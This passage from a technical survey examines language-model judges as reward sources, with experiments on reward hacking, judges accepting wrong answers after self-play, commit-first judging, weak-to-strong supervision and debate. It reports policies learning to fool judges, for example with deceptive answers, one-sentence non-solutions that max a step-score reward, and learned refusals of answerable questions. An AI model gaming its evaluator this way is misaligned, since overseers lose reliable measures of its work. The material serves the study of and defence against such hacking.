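To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several judges, using another reward model as the gold standard. Five judges were classifier heads that ranked 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. The researchers made a sixth by squeezing the gold-standard scores together without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly but its scores barely differed. Training with this judge raised the policy's gold-standard score much more slowly than training with less accurate heads did.

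For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one imperfect head worked better than training on the gold-standard score directly. It then lost this lead, because policies trained with imperfect heads levelled off sooner and sometimes began to decline. After one pass, the gain in the gold-standard score correlated at 0.83 with the judge's variance and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of judges, one of them built to be an extreme case, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a reason to prefer inaccurate judges.

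Flatness depends on the policy as well as the judge. The same judge may give one policy's answers widely different scores and another's almost equal ones. In further tests with published heads, the best judge differed from one policy to the next. If a policy is more capable than its judge and the judge can't tell its good answers from its very good ones, training can stall long before the policy is as good as it could be. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

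GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which amplifies small differences and should reduce the harm from a judge that compresses all its scores into a narrow range. But the division also amplifies noise, and it cannot restore distinctions that the judge never made.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

Margins are a particular problem for reasoning judges because, after writing its analysis, a judge usually puts nearly all the probability on one verdict token. This makes the probability little more informative as a reward than a yes or no. *RRC* measured this for a judge that graded single answers and found that the probability of a favourable verdict was below 0.1 in 42% of cases and above 0.9 in 46%.

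This helps explain why the generative judge in that paper lost most of its advantage over a classifier head once both supplied rewards. Suppose a judge compares each of four answers with a fixed reference answer and estimates the probabilities that they are better than it as 0.01, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99. GRPO adjusts these to rewards of about −1.73, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.59. The policy learns to avoid the first answer but almost nothing about which of the other three is best, although the judge might rank them correctly if it compared them directly.

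The remedy is to have the judge only compare answers, and to compute the reward from the results. In one version, the judge compares the policy's answers to the same prompt with one another, and each answer earns points for its wins. If four answers win 0, 1, 2 and 3 comparisons, their adjusted rewards are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In the other version, the judge compares each answer with a set of *anchors*, which are answers that a fixed reference model wrote beforehand. Because the anchors stay the same, the standard doesn't shift as the policy improves.

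The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy that reasons before it answers, trained with judges of the same size. AlpacaEval2 is a chat benchmark on which another model, here GPT-5, picks the better of two answers. MMLU-Redux and MATH-500 have known correct answers.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 27.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 | – |
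| Classifier head | 33.2 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Generative judge, verdict probability | 35.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Generative judge, wins among answers | 38.7 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Generative judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 56.9 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

With verdict probabilities as the reward, the generative judge beat the head by 2.6 points on chat but did slightly worse on both tests with known answers. With rewards based on wins, it was well ahead on all three. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra computation. In a comparison that used smaller judges, averaging the probabilities from several analyses took as many judgements as using wins among answers, but it scored 30.1% on AlpacaEval2, compared with 36.4% for wins.

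*RRC* argues that a reward should reflect how much better one answer is than another, as well as which is better. Counting wins among the policy's own answers measures this margin poorly. If the judge's verdicts are consistent, eight answers always earn 0 to 7 wins, evenly spaced, however much they differ in quality. The reward is therefore never flat, but it also pushes the policy strongly toward one of two equally good answers. Comparing answers with anchors instead can capture the margin, because two similar answers will beat about the same number of anchors. The anchored version did slightly better in most of the tests with these judges.

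Two gaps limit the conclusion about judge types. The experiment used only the classifier head's ordinary scores, so it doesn't show whether turning them into ranks would also help. The researchers also saved the policy every 100 steps and kept the version that GPT-4o rated highest on validation prompts. This is sensible practice, but it discards the later stages of training, in which Liu and colleagues saw policies collapse or learn to deceive. The results show that ranking makes training with a generative judge more efficient, but not whether it makes the judge harder to hack.

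### Repairs for each kind of judge

For **classifier heads**, the simplest fix is an ensemble of heads. Like the panels discussed earlier, an ensemble reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Razin and colleagues suggest that a combination of heads is also less likely than any single head to be flat for a given policy.

A head can also learn from its own mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that searches for answers the head scores wrongly. REFORM starts with a policy that reliably writes good answers. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely next tokens and favors those that the head gives a low score. The result should be a fluent, good answer that the head underrates. To find bad answers that the head overrates, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favors high scores.

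REFORM does this for the 5% of training pairs that the head orders most confidently, because earlier work suggests that these pairs influence it most. It adds the new answers that the head ranks incorrectly to the training data, with the correct order, and trains a new head. For one safety dataset, this enlarged the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, whereas a competing method that recombines existing pairs needed 340,296.

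The new heads lost less accuracy, on average, when another model padded the answers, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. They did slightly worse when it capitalized harmful words. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but both drops are within the error expected from 512 test pairs. Policies trained with a new head produced less harmful answers, according to Gemini, and their answers remained about as readable. That training stopped early, so it didn't test the head against prolonged optimization.

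Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim universal robustness, since no search can cover every possible failure. A greater obstacle for scalable oversight is that the method labels an answer as good because a well-behaved policy wrote it. That assumption is reasonable for judging whether a reply is harmful, but much less so for judging a research plan or a long proof, where even a well-intentioned policy can be wrong.

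For **implicit rewards**, Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models, the IPO loss and a tighter KL constraint all reduced overoptimization. Stopping training early also helps, but knowing when to stop requires an independent measure of quality, because the judge's accuracy doesn't show when quality has peaked.

For **generative judges**, longer reasoning and imitation of a stronger judge postponed or hid the failure, while rubrics and a KL penalty did little. Liu and colleagues suggest training the judge on deceptive answers, updating its instructions as new tricks appear and combining several judges. Training on deceptive answers resembles REFORM, but somebody has to recognize those answers and label them correctly. The gold-standard judge in their experiment could not do this, though people could, because anyone who reads the answers can see that the policy has not done what the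 user asked. On a task that people can't check, the deceptive answers might go into the training data with high scores.

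## Audits of judges that have no reference answer

A hidden answer key avoids the weakness of Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge, which the policy also fooled. The judge that scores the policy never sees the key. A program compares the policy's final answers with the key, and the result is not used in training. The researcher can then count how many wrong answers the judge accepts before and after the policy adapts to the judge.

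### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou applied this design to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote and scored four answers to each of 128 questions, and DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou told the policy to return only a final answer and a short trace of its working. This left it little room to reason, and it got about 20% of the questions right, like a stronger policy on problems too hard for it.

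After training, the judge passed 94% of the answers to the 1,319 test questions, up from 72%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the inflation came from the judge's scores, not from DPO. Padding doesn't explain it either, because the wrong answers that passed were shorter on average after training than before.

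Self-play does not always produce this result. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed between 23% and 25% in all five runs.

### Separate judges of different strength

A model that grades its own answers might be unusually lenient. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate judges that did not change during training. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of held-out GSM8K problems. The judges were ordinary chat models that immediately answered "Yes" or "No", and the reward came from the relative probability of the two words. Wang used GRPO without a KL penalty to train the policy in each of 12 policy-judge pairs for at least 150 steps, and repeated each pair two to four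 times.

The table shows the seven pairs with the smaller policy. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
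|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The policy lost most of its ability to solve the problems when trained with the weakest judges, but its accuracy was unchanged with the strongest. In all 12 pairs, the average gain in held-out accuracy stayed at or below four points throughout training, which is about the size of the sampling error with 200 test problems. The judges' acceptance of the same held-out answers rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it.

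Accuracy might have stayed flat because of the training recipe rather than the judge, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's scores explain why it had not improved before. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the recipe may have been too short or too weak for it.

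The results would have looked better if measured by accuracy on the training problems, which rose early in 11 of the 12 pairs, sometimes by more than 20 points. Wang examined four of these cases and found that the policy's random samples had mostly become more like the answers that were already its most likely. In one case, accuracy on held-out problems rose by 23 points in 50 steps for random samples, but by only 3.5 points for the most likely answers, which is within the margin of error.

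One wrong answer that passed contained an ordinary addition error. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5 7B judge, the strongest in the experiment, scored this solution 0.82. The text contains no trick, and a reader who checked the method but not the final sum could miss the mistake too.

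### What determines how far the hacking goes

A judge might be vulnerable because it is weak at judging, or because the policy is too capable relative to it. To compare these explanations, Wang measured the depth of hacking as

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate before training. This is the share of the judge's remaining room for error that the policy has used up. For the smaller policy and the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.86, so $h$ is about 0.8.

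Hacking eventually reached a shallower depth for judges with a higher initial AUC (Spearman correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the gap between judge and policy was only −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. However, Wang defines the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The second term is constant for any one policy, so the gap and the AUC rank that policy's judges identically. The two explanations differ only in how they compare the two policies, and 12 pairs are too few to separate them.

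One planned comparison counts against the gap explanation. The smaller policy with the 3B Qwen judge has a larger gap than the larger policy with the 7B Qwen judge, so the smaller policy should have taken longer to hack its judge. Instead, its hacking reached half its possible depth after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other pair.

AUC does not fully explain hacking either. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2 3B had almost the same AUC on the larger policy's answers (0.702 and 0.697), yet hacking used up 98% of the available room with Qwen and 80% with Llama. A developer can use AUC on the policy's initial answers to rule out poor judges, but a high AUC does not guarantee that a judge will resist hacking during training.

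### Larger models and longer training

In Zhou's and Wang's experiments, the judge's reward hardly improved accuracy at any point, but in a larger experiment accuracy rose before it fell. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on problems like those in AIME, the competition used in earlier tests. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and reached 73%, compared with 77% for training on the answer key. After that, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The paper proposes debate as a remedy.

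*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a few known answers may be enough to prevent the decline. In its long training runs, accuracy collapsed late while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to incorrect solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% or 10% of the prompts stabilized training. This is practical only where experts can solve a small sample of the problems.

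### Errors that pass other judges too

If a policy learned the quirks of one judge, a developer could detect the hacking by scoring the policy's answers with another judge. Zhou tested this by having other models score the answers from the GSM8K experiment. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
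| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after self-play, including those that had taken no part in training. The strict panel accepted 55% of wrong answers and only about 64% of correct ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct. Llama's acceptance of wrong answers rose by nine points, compared with 26 for the training judge, so part of what the policy learned was specific to Qwen or to Qwen and Gemma.

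After the policy was trained against the panel, the panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41% on a smaller test set. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%, and true accuracy did not change. A policy that has to satisfy several judges apparently learns errors that convince a wider range of judges.

Wang found less transfer. Errors that the policies learned against the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama-3.2 3B, while errors learned against the larger Qwen judges fooled it in part. A weak judge may accept many kinds of answers that other judges reject, so a policy can score well without learning errors that would fool a better judge. A second judge is therefore more likely to expose hacking when the first is weak than when it is good.

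### When the policy is usually right

The gap between pass rate and accuracy was small in Zhou's high-accuracy controls, as the bound derived earlier implies. When Qwen3 policies could reason before answering, they solved 76–88% of the school mathematics problems, and the gap after self-play was 9 to 13 points instead of 74. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the policy was right 89% of the time, and the judge's pass rate was four points below that.

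The judge was still unreliable after self-play. It accepted 54% of the wrong answers in a test on new mathematics problems where the policy reasoned first.

Policies can fall into the exposed range without artificial limits on their reasoning. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, with full reasoning, and checked them with hidden unit tests. A single program passed about 27% of the time. When the same model chose among all 16, the success rate rose only to 29%, but the model's approval of the chosen program exceeded the true success rate by 59 points, compared with 20 points for a single program.

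A judge's pass rate can also change greatly with the wording of its instructions, even when the work it judges stays the same. Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate on these programs was 11 points below the true success rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a more lenient one.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's bound suggests making the judge commit to its own answer first, and this also worked in practice. With the candidate answer visible, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write "My answer" and a value first, and the rule accepted only candidates that matched that value. Hiding the candidate until the judge had finished gave almost the same result, and in that version the judge accepted 97% of correct answers.

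The comparison does not show that reasoning before a verdict is useless. Zhou's standard prompt had the judge return only a short record with two scores and an explanation, in at most 256 tokens. If the recompute version used the same format, the judge had little room to do the calculation. Requiring an explicit answer changed both what the judge wrote and the system's rule for accepting.

Using the repaired judge as the reward also prevented the hacking. Across three runs, the repaired judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% on the same questions. However, the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

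These conditions were favourable because the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning restricted, solved about 20%. In the coding experiment, having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the inflation from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 points to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

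Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem with a much stronger judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 candidate programs over 12 rounds for each of four small Python tasks, and the best two from each round guided the next. Half of each program's score came from visible unit tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Hidden tests identified programs that scored at least 0.8 but were wrong. Two tasks were so easy that the first programs were already correct. The table gives the number of high-scoring wrong programs out of 96 for each of two runs on the other two tasks.

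| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parse durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the winning program merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. The ordinary judge found the faulty line and correctly described what it did, but misread the task as requiring this and cited it as the reason for a perfect score. On the second task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed inputs that it should have rejected. In one run, the programs ended up exactly as good as that solution, passing two thirds of the hidden tests while scoring 0.99.

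A developer can check for this in advance by asking the judge to solve some tasks with known answers. In Gozel's test, three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence. Neither Opus nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ever solved the duration task. Haiku solved the interval task in all three attempts, and Opus solved it in only one. Haiku was also the better ordinary judge of the interval task, letting through 4 wrong programs while Opus let through 90 or more. But Opus's perfect result with commitment may be partly luck, since on another attempt it could have committed to a wrong solution.

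The study is small, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The study's survey of common practice is easier to generalize. None of the 24 relevant default judge configurations in eight evaluation frameworks required the judge to commit to an answer. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem when the judge could already see the candidate, as in the version that failed in Zhou's test.

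### Correct answers that the judge rejects

Ordinary judges also reject some correct answers, as judges that commit first do. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) examined 4,530 answers about solar-cell research, written by retrieval systems, which look up documents before they answer. When shown the correct answer, Claude Opus agreed with the answer key 99.4% of the time. Without it, Opus rejected 31% of correct answers, because it could not check statistics about the document collection. No policy was adapting to the judge, so 31% is its error rate on ordinary correct answers.

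A policy trained with such rejections as part of its reward can learn to withhold answers it could have given correctly. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judges, which gave direct verdicts, accepted so many answers at their default threshold that the policies never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance also tested stricter thresholds.

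The strictest version of one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the Llama policy still answered questions about present-day capitals, but it said "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions about former states' capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policy correctly answered 94% of the questions it had stopped answering.

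To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 training answers, using a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. The policy refused 5% of the new questions when all 12 verdicts were favourable and 90% when all were unfavourable. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or abstention rate. A majority vote of five judges did nearly as much damage, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

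By contrast, when the judge wrongly *accepted* false facts, a policy memorized them for the training questions but hardly carried them over to new ones. This is compatible with Zhou's results, because a policy can reuse a convincing way of writing a solution on any problem, but not a false fact about one country. Yue and Vance found that habits of form, such as longer answers, did spread to new questions. An audit should therefore check both the kinds of question a policy has stopped answering and the wrong answers it now gives.

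### Do classifier heads withstand the same test?

Zhou, Wang, and Yue and Vance tested only generative judges. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, compared a generative judge with one that is similar to a classifier head. Both use the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen backbone. The generative judge's score comes from the probabilities of the verdict tokens. The other judge has a trained head that computes a probability for each possible verdict from the last hidden state. The researchers adjusted both sets of scores on 1,024 labelled answers from other models so that, for example, a score of 0.8 would mean an 80% chance of being correct.

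They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps using rewards from each judge, then repeated the training with the answer key and with random rewards. The table gives each trained policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out competition problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Verdict-token judge | 75.5% |
| Head | 76.8% |
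| Answer key | 76.9% |

The head did as well as the answer key, but its lead over the verdict-token judge is within the margin of error. During training, the head's stated probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the verdict-token judge. When only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, the head ranked that answer first 59% of the time, and the verdict-token judge did so 52% of the time.

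The policy showed no signs of hacking either judge, and both judges slightly underrated its answers throughout, so the head's form can't explain the lack of hacking. The judges were about 15 times the size of the policy, which already solved most of the problems, and training was short. On problems the policy usually failed, the head became overconfident, with an average score of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. Even so, the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% over 50 steps. These are single runs by a company testing its own model, and the head learned from general decision tasks instead of preference pairs, so the results may not carry over to ordinary reward models.

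Heads trained on preferences have a further disadvantage in this kind of test, because their scores only rank answers to the same question against each other. Agnihotri and Kapoor separately tested one with 8 billion parameters on single answers. Before any adjustment, its scores implied that 90% of the answers were correct, when 47% were. It separated correct from wrong answers about as well as the much larger verdict-token judge, with an AUC of 0.708 against 0.709. The researchers' own head reached 0.809.

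Judges that score each step with a number have failed badly when policies were trained against them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems against two such judges. With a Skywork judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rewording the policy's solutions without changing their mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward, so the policy had partly learned a style that the judge favoured.

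With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The system used the lowest step score as the reward, so a solution that made no claims had no wrong step to lower it. This failure is stronger evidence against the scoring rule than against heads, since a generative judge that looked only for wrong steps would have the same weakness. *VeriGate* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a rule that multiplies the step scores. The reward rose quickly while the correctness of final answers hardly changed.

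The two sets of experiments with numerical scores differ in the judge's size, the policy's initial accuracy and the scoring rule, so it is unclear which of these protected the large head. Separating these factors would require training the same policy against a head and a generative judge, on problems the policy mostly fails, until at least one of the two judges breaks down.

Long-reasoning judges need the same test. Zhou's ordinary judges had little room to reason, and those of Wang and of Yue and Vance had none. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that wrote long analyses, but measured quality with another judge. Repeating their experiment on problems with hidden answers would show whether a judge's long reasoning stops a policy from learning to exploit it or only makes the policy learn errors that are harder to detect.

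## Judges weaker than the models they oversee

A judge that settles on its own answer before assessing another is hard to mislead, but only on problems it can solve. Correct labels are also scarce for harder problems. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that when a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty, people may need a model's help to find the errors in an answer. The policy may then have more information about the quality of its answer than the judge or anyone who could label it.

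Each type of judge can draw on the strong model's knowledge. A classifier head can take the model's hidden states as input, an implicit reward uses its probabilities, and a generative judge can read its arguments. In every case, the judge may also pick up the strong model's errors.

### Training a strong head on weak labels

A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code follows the user's instructions. Labels then only have to show which of the things the model already represents counts as "good", and labels with many mistakes might be enough for that. This argument suits a classifier head well because a head works directly from hidden states.

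Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human labeller. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the *student*, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its *ceiling*. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

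$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak labeller}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak labeller}}$$

If the labeller is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80% when training included an extra loss term that encourages confident predictions. This term makes GPT-4 less likely to copy the weaker model's mistakes.

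Results were particularly poor on reward modelling, the task that matters most here. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that the student rarely recovered more than 20% of the performance gap on this task. Burns and colleagues got the best improvement by first training the student on the task's text without labels, much as GRAM later did, but it still stayed far below its ceiling. They concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

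They also give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiment. The student's pretraining data contained plenty of human-level work, so its human-level knowledge was probably easy to draw out, but superhuman knowledge might not be. Future models will also represent human behaviour in detail, so it might be easier for a student to learn what a human labeller would say, mistakes included, than to learn what is true.

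*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves when a student should beat its teacher. Suppose that the student can compute any function in a convex set, such as all linear heads on fixed hidden states, and that the true score $f^*$ belongs to this set. Training on the teacher's scores $w$ selects the member $s$ that is closest to them. In mean squared error,

$$\|s - f^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|w - f^*\|^2 - \|s - w\|^2$$

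The student's error is therefore lower than its teacher's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07. But if the teacher overrates long answers and the hidden states encode length, the head can copy that mistake exactly. The two then don't disagree, and the inequality does not guarantee any gain.

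The proof keeps the hidden states fixed. Full fine-tuning changes them, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that it works better in practice. But those changes may make the judge less general. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), Le, Cao and colleagues trained heads on 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, using labels from teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each student on one of three helpfulness datasets or one of three harmlessness datasets, then tested it on all three datasets in that group.

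Students that did well on familiar data often gained little elsewhere. One Qwen student beat its teacher by 1.5 percentage points on the harmlessness dataset it had learned from, but by only 0.5 on another. A second student recovered 1,537% of the gap between its teacher and the ceiling on familiar data, yet transferred negatively to a new dataset, by 0.4 points. A percentage that large means the teacher and the ceiling had almost the same accuracy, and performance gap recovered (PGR) is not very informative when the gap is that small.

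Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels pulls a student's hidden states toward features of one dataset. They added a penalty on the squared distance between the student's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original model. After training on UltraFeedback, the penalty raised a student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 points to 4.4. The penalized version was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, although one penalized student still fell 2.6 points behind its teacher on new data. The improvement supports the idea that pretrained hidden states hold general knowledge about quality, and suggests that training on weak labels without such a penalty can damage that knowledge.

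These experiments use weak labels but a strong judge. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a further problem that arises when the judge is small. Its critic learned to tell a model's genuine reasoning from a generator's imitations. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it fitted shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from. The critic was judging whether reasoning was authentic, not whether it was correct, but Liu and colleagues likewise found that a judge's performance on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to its value in training.

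### Likelihoods from the same model and from another

With an implicit reward, the policy is its own judge, so a developer doesn't have to find another judge that stays as capable as the policy. But the judge then shares the policy's errors. A policy that has strongly learned a falsehood assigns it a high probability. If the reference model has learned it equally strongly, subtracting that model's log-likelihood leaves a reward close to zero, which doesn't reveal the error.

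Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured this blind spot with plain likelihoods, without a reference model or any training on preferences. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer. The score is the second model's *perplexity*, or average surprise, over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$\text{CMP}(x,y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

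If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the score is 2. If it gives every token 0.01, the score is 100, which suggests an error.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the second model's surprise separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models. The AUC for the answering model's own surprise was 0.61. The best result came from Qwen2.5 and OLMo, two models of about 7 billion parameters from different families. Qwen2.5's surprise at OLMo's answers had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for OLMo's own surprise. Across the MMLU pairs, the difference in the two models' accuracy had no detectable effect on how well the check worked.

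On the open trivia questions in TriviaQA, by contrast, the check worked better when the second model was much more accurate than the first (a correlation of 0.63). A second model can't detect an error caused by a gap in knowledge that it shares. For Mistral and Qwen, two 7-billion-parameter models with almost equal accuracy, the check's AUC was 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85.

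Models of the same size also aren't necessarily equally capable. Qwen answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and OLMo 56%. Gorbett and Jana did not test a checker less accurate than the model it checks, as an overseer of a stronger policy would be. They also warn that the checker may penalize a correct answer for unfamiliar wording. Implicit rewards have the same weakness. Multiple-choice answers largely avoid it, which may partly explain the better results on MMLU.

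The next table compares the average AUCs of three ways of using the second model, for pairs whose accuracies differ by more than five points.

| Use of the second model | MMLU | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Yes/No verdict | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Surprise at the answer | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Answers the question itself, then a program compares | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

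The direct verdicts were close to chance, although these models had not been trained as judges. Having the second model answer independently worked best throughout, by a wide margin on GSM8K's mathematics problems, but it takes more compute because that model has to write an answer. Like the commit-first repair, it also depends on the second model being able to solve the problem.

### Letting a weak judge read arguments

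A judge that can't find an error may still recognize it once somebody points it out. This is the hope behind debate, and it favours generative judges, which can follow an argument and check its steps. A developer can also give a critique to a classifier head, but Huang and colleagues found that heads did not consistently benefit from one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how debate holds up as the gap between debaters and judge grows. In their version, two models argue for opposite answers and a third decides. They rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater on the Elo scale used in chess, where a judge with rating $E_G$ succeeds against debaters with rating $E_H$ with probability

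$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. This result is compatible with Wang's finding that hacking depends more clearly on the judge's quality than on the gap. On another dataset, BoolQ, neither rating changed much with capability.

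Success still fell as the gap widened. For a general gap of 400 points, at which the stronger player should win ten games out of eleven, Engels and colleagues estimate that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from a judge that picks sides at random. This estimate already assumes the best number of intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. It comes from lines fitted to the ratings, and the debaters were told to persuade but not trained to do so.

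Experiments on whether debate improves a judge's accuracy had mixed results at first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate helped when the debaters could see a passage that the judge couldn't. The gains were small or absent when the judge saw everything, as in Zachary Kenton's 2024 experiments with weak judges. Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case. In their setup, a strong model writes a solution, the same model acting as critic decides whether to agree with it, and a weaker judge rules on whether the solution is correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the strong model defends its solution without a critic.

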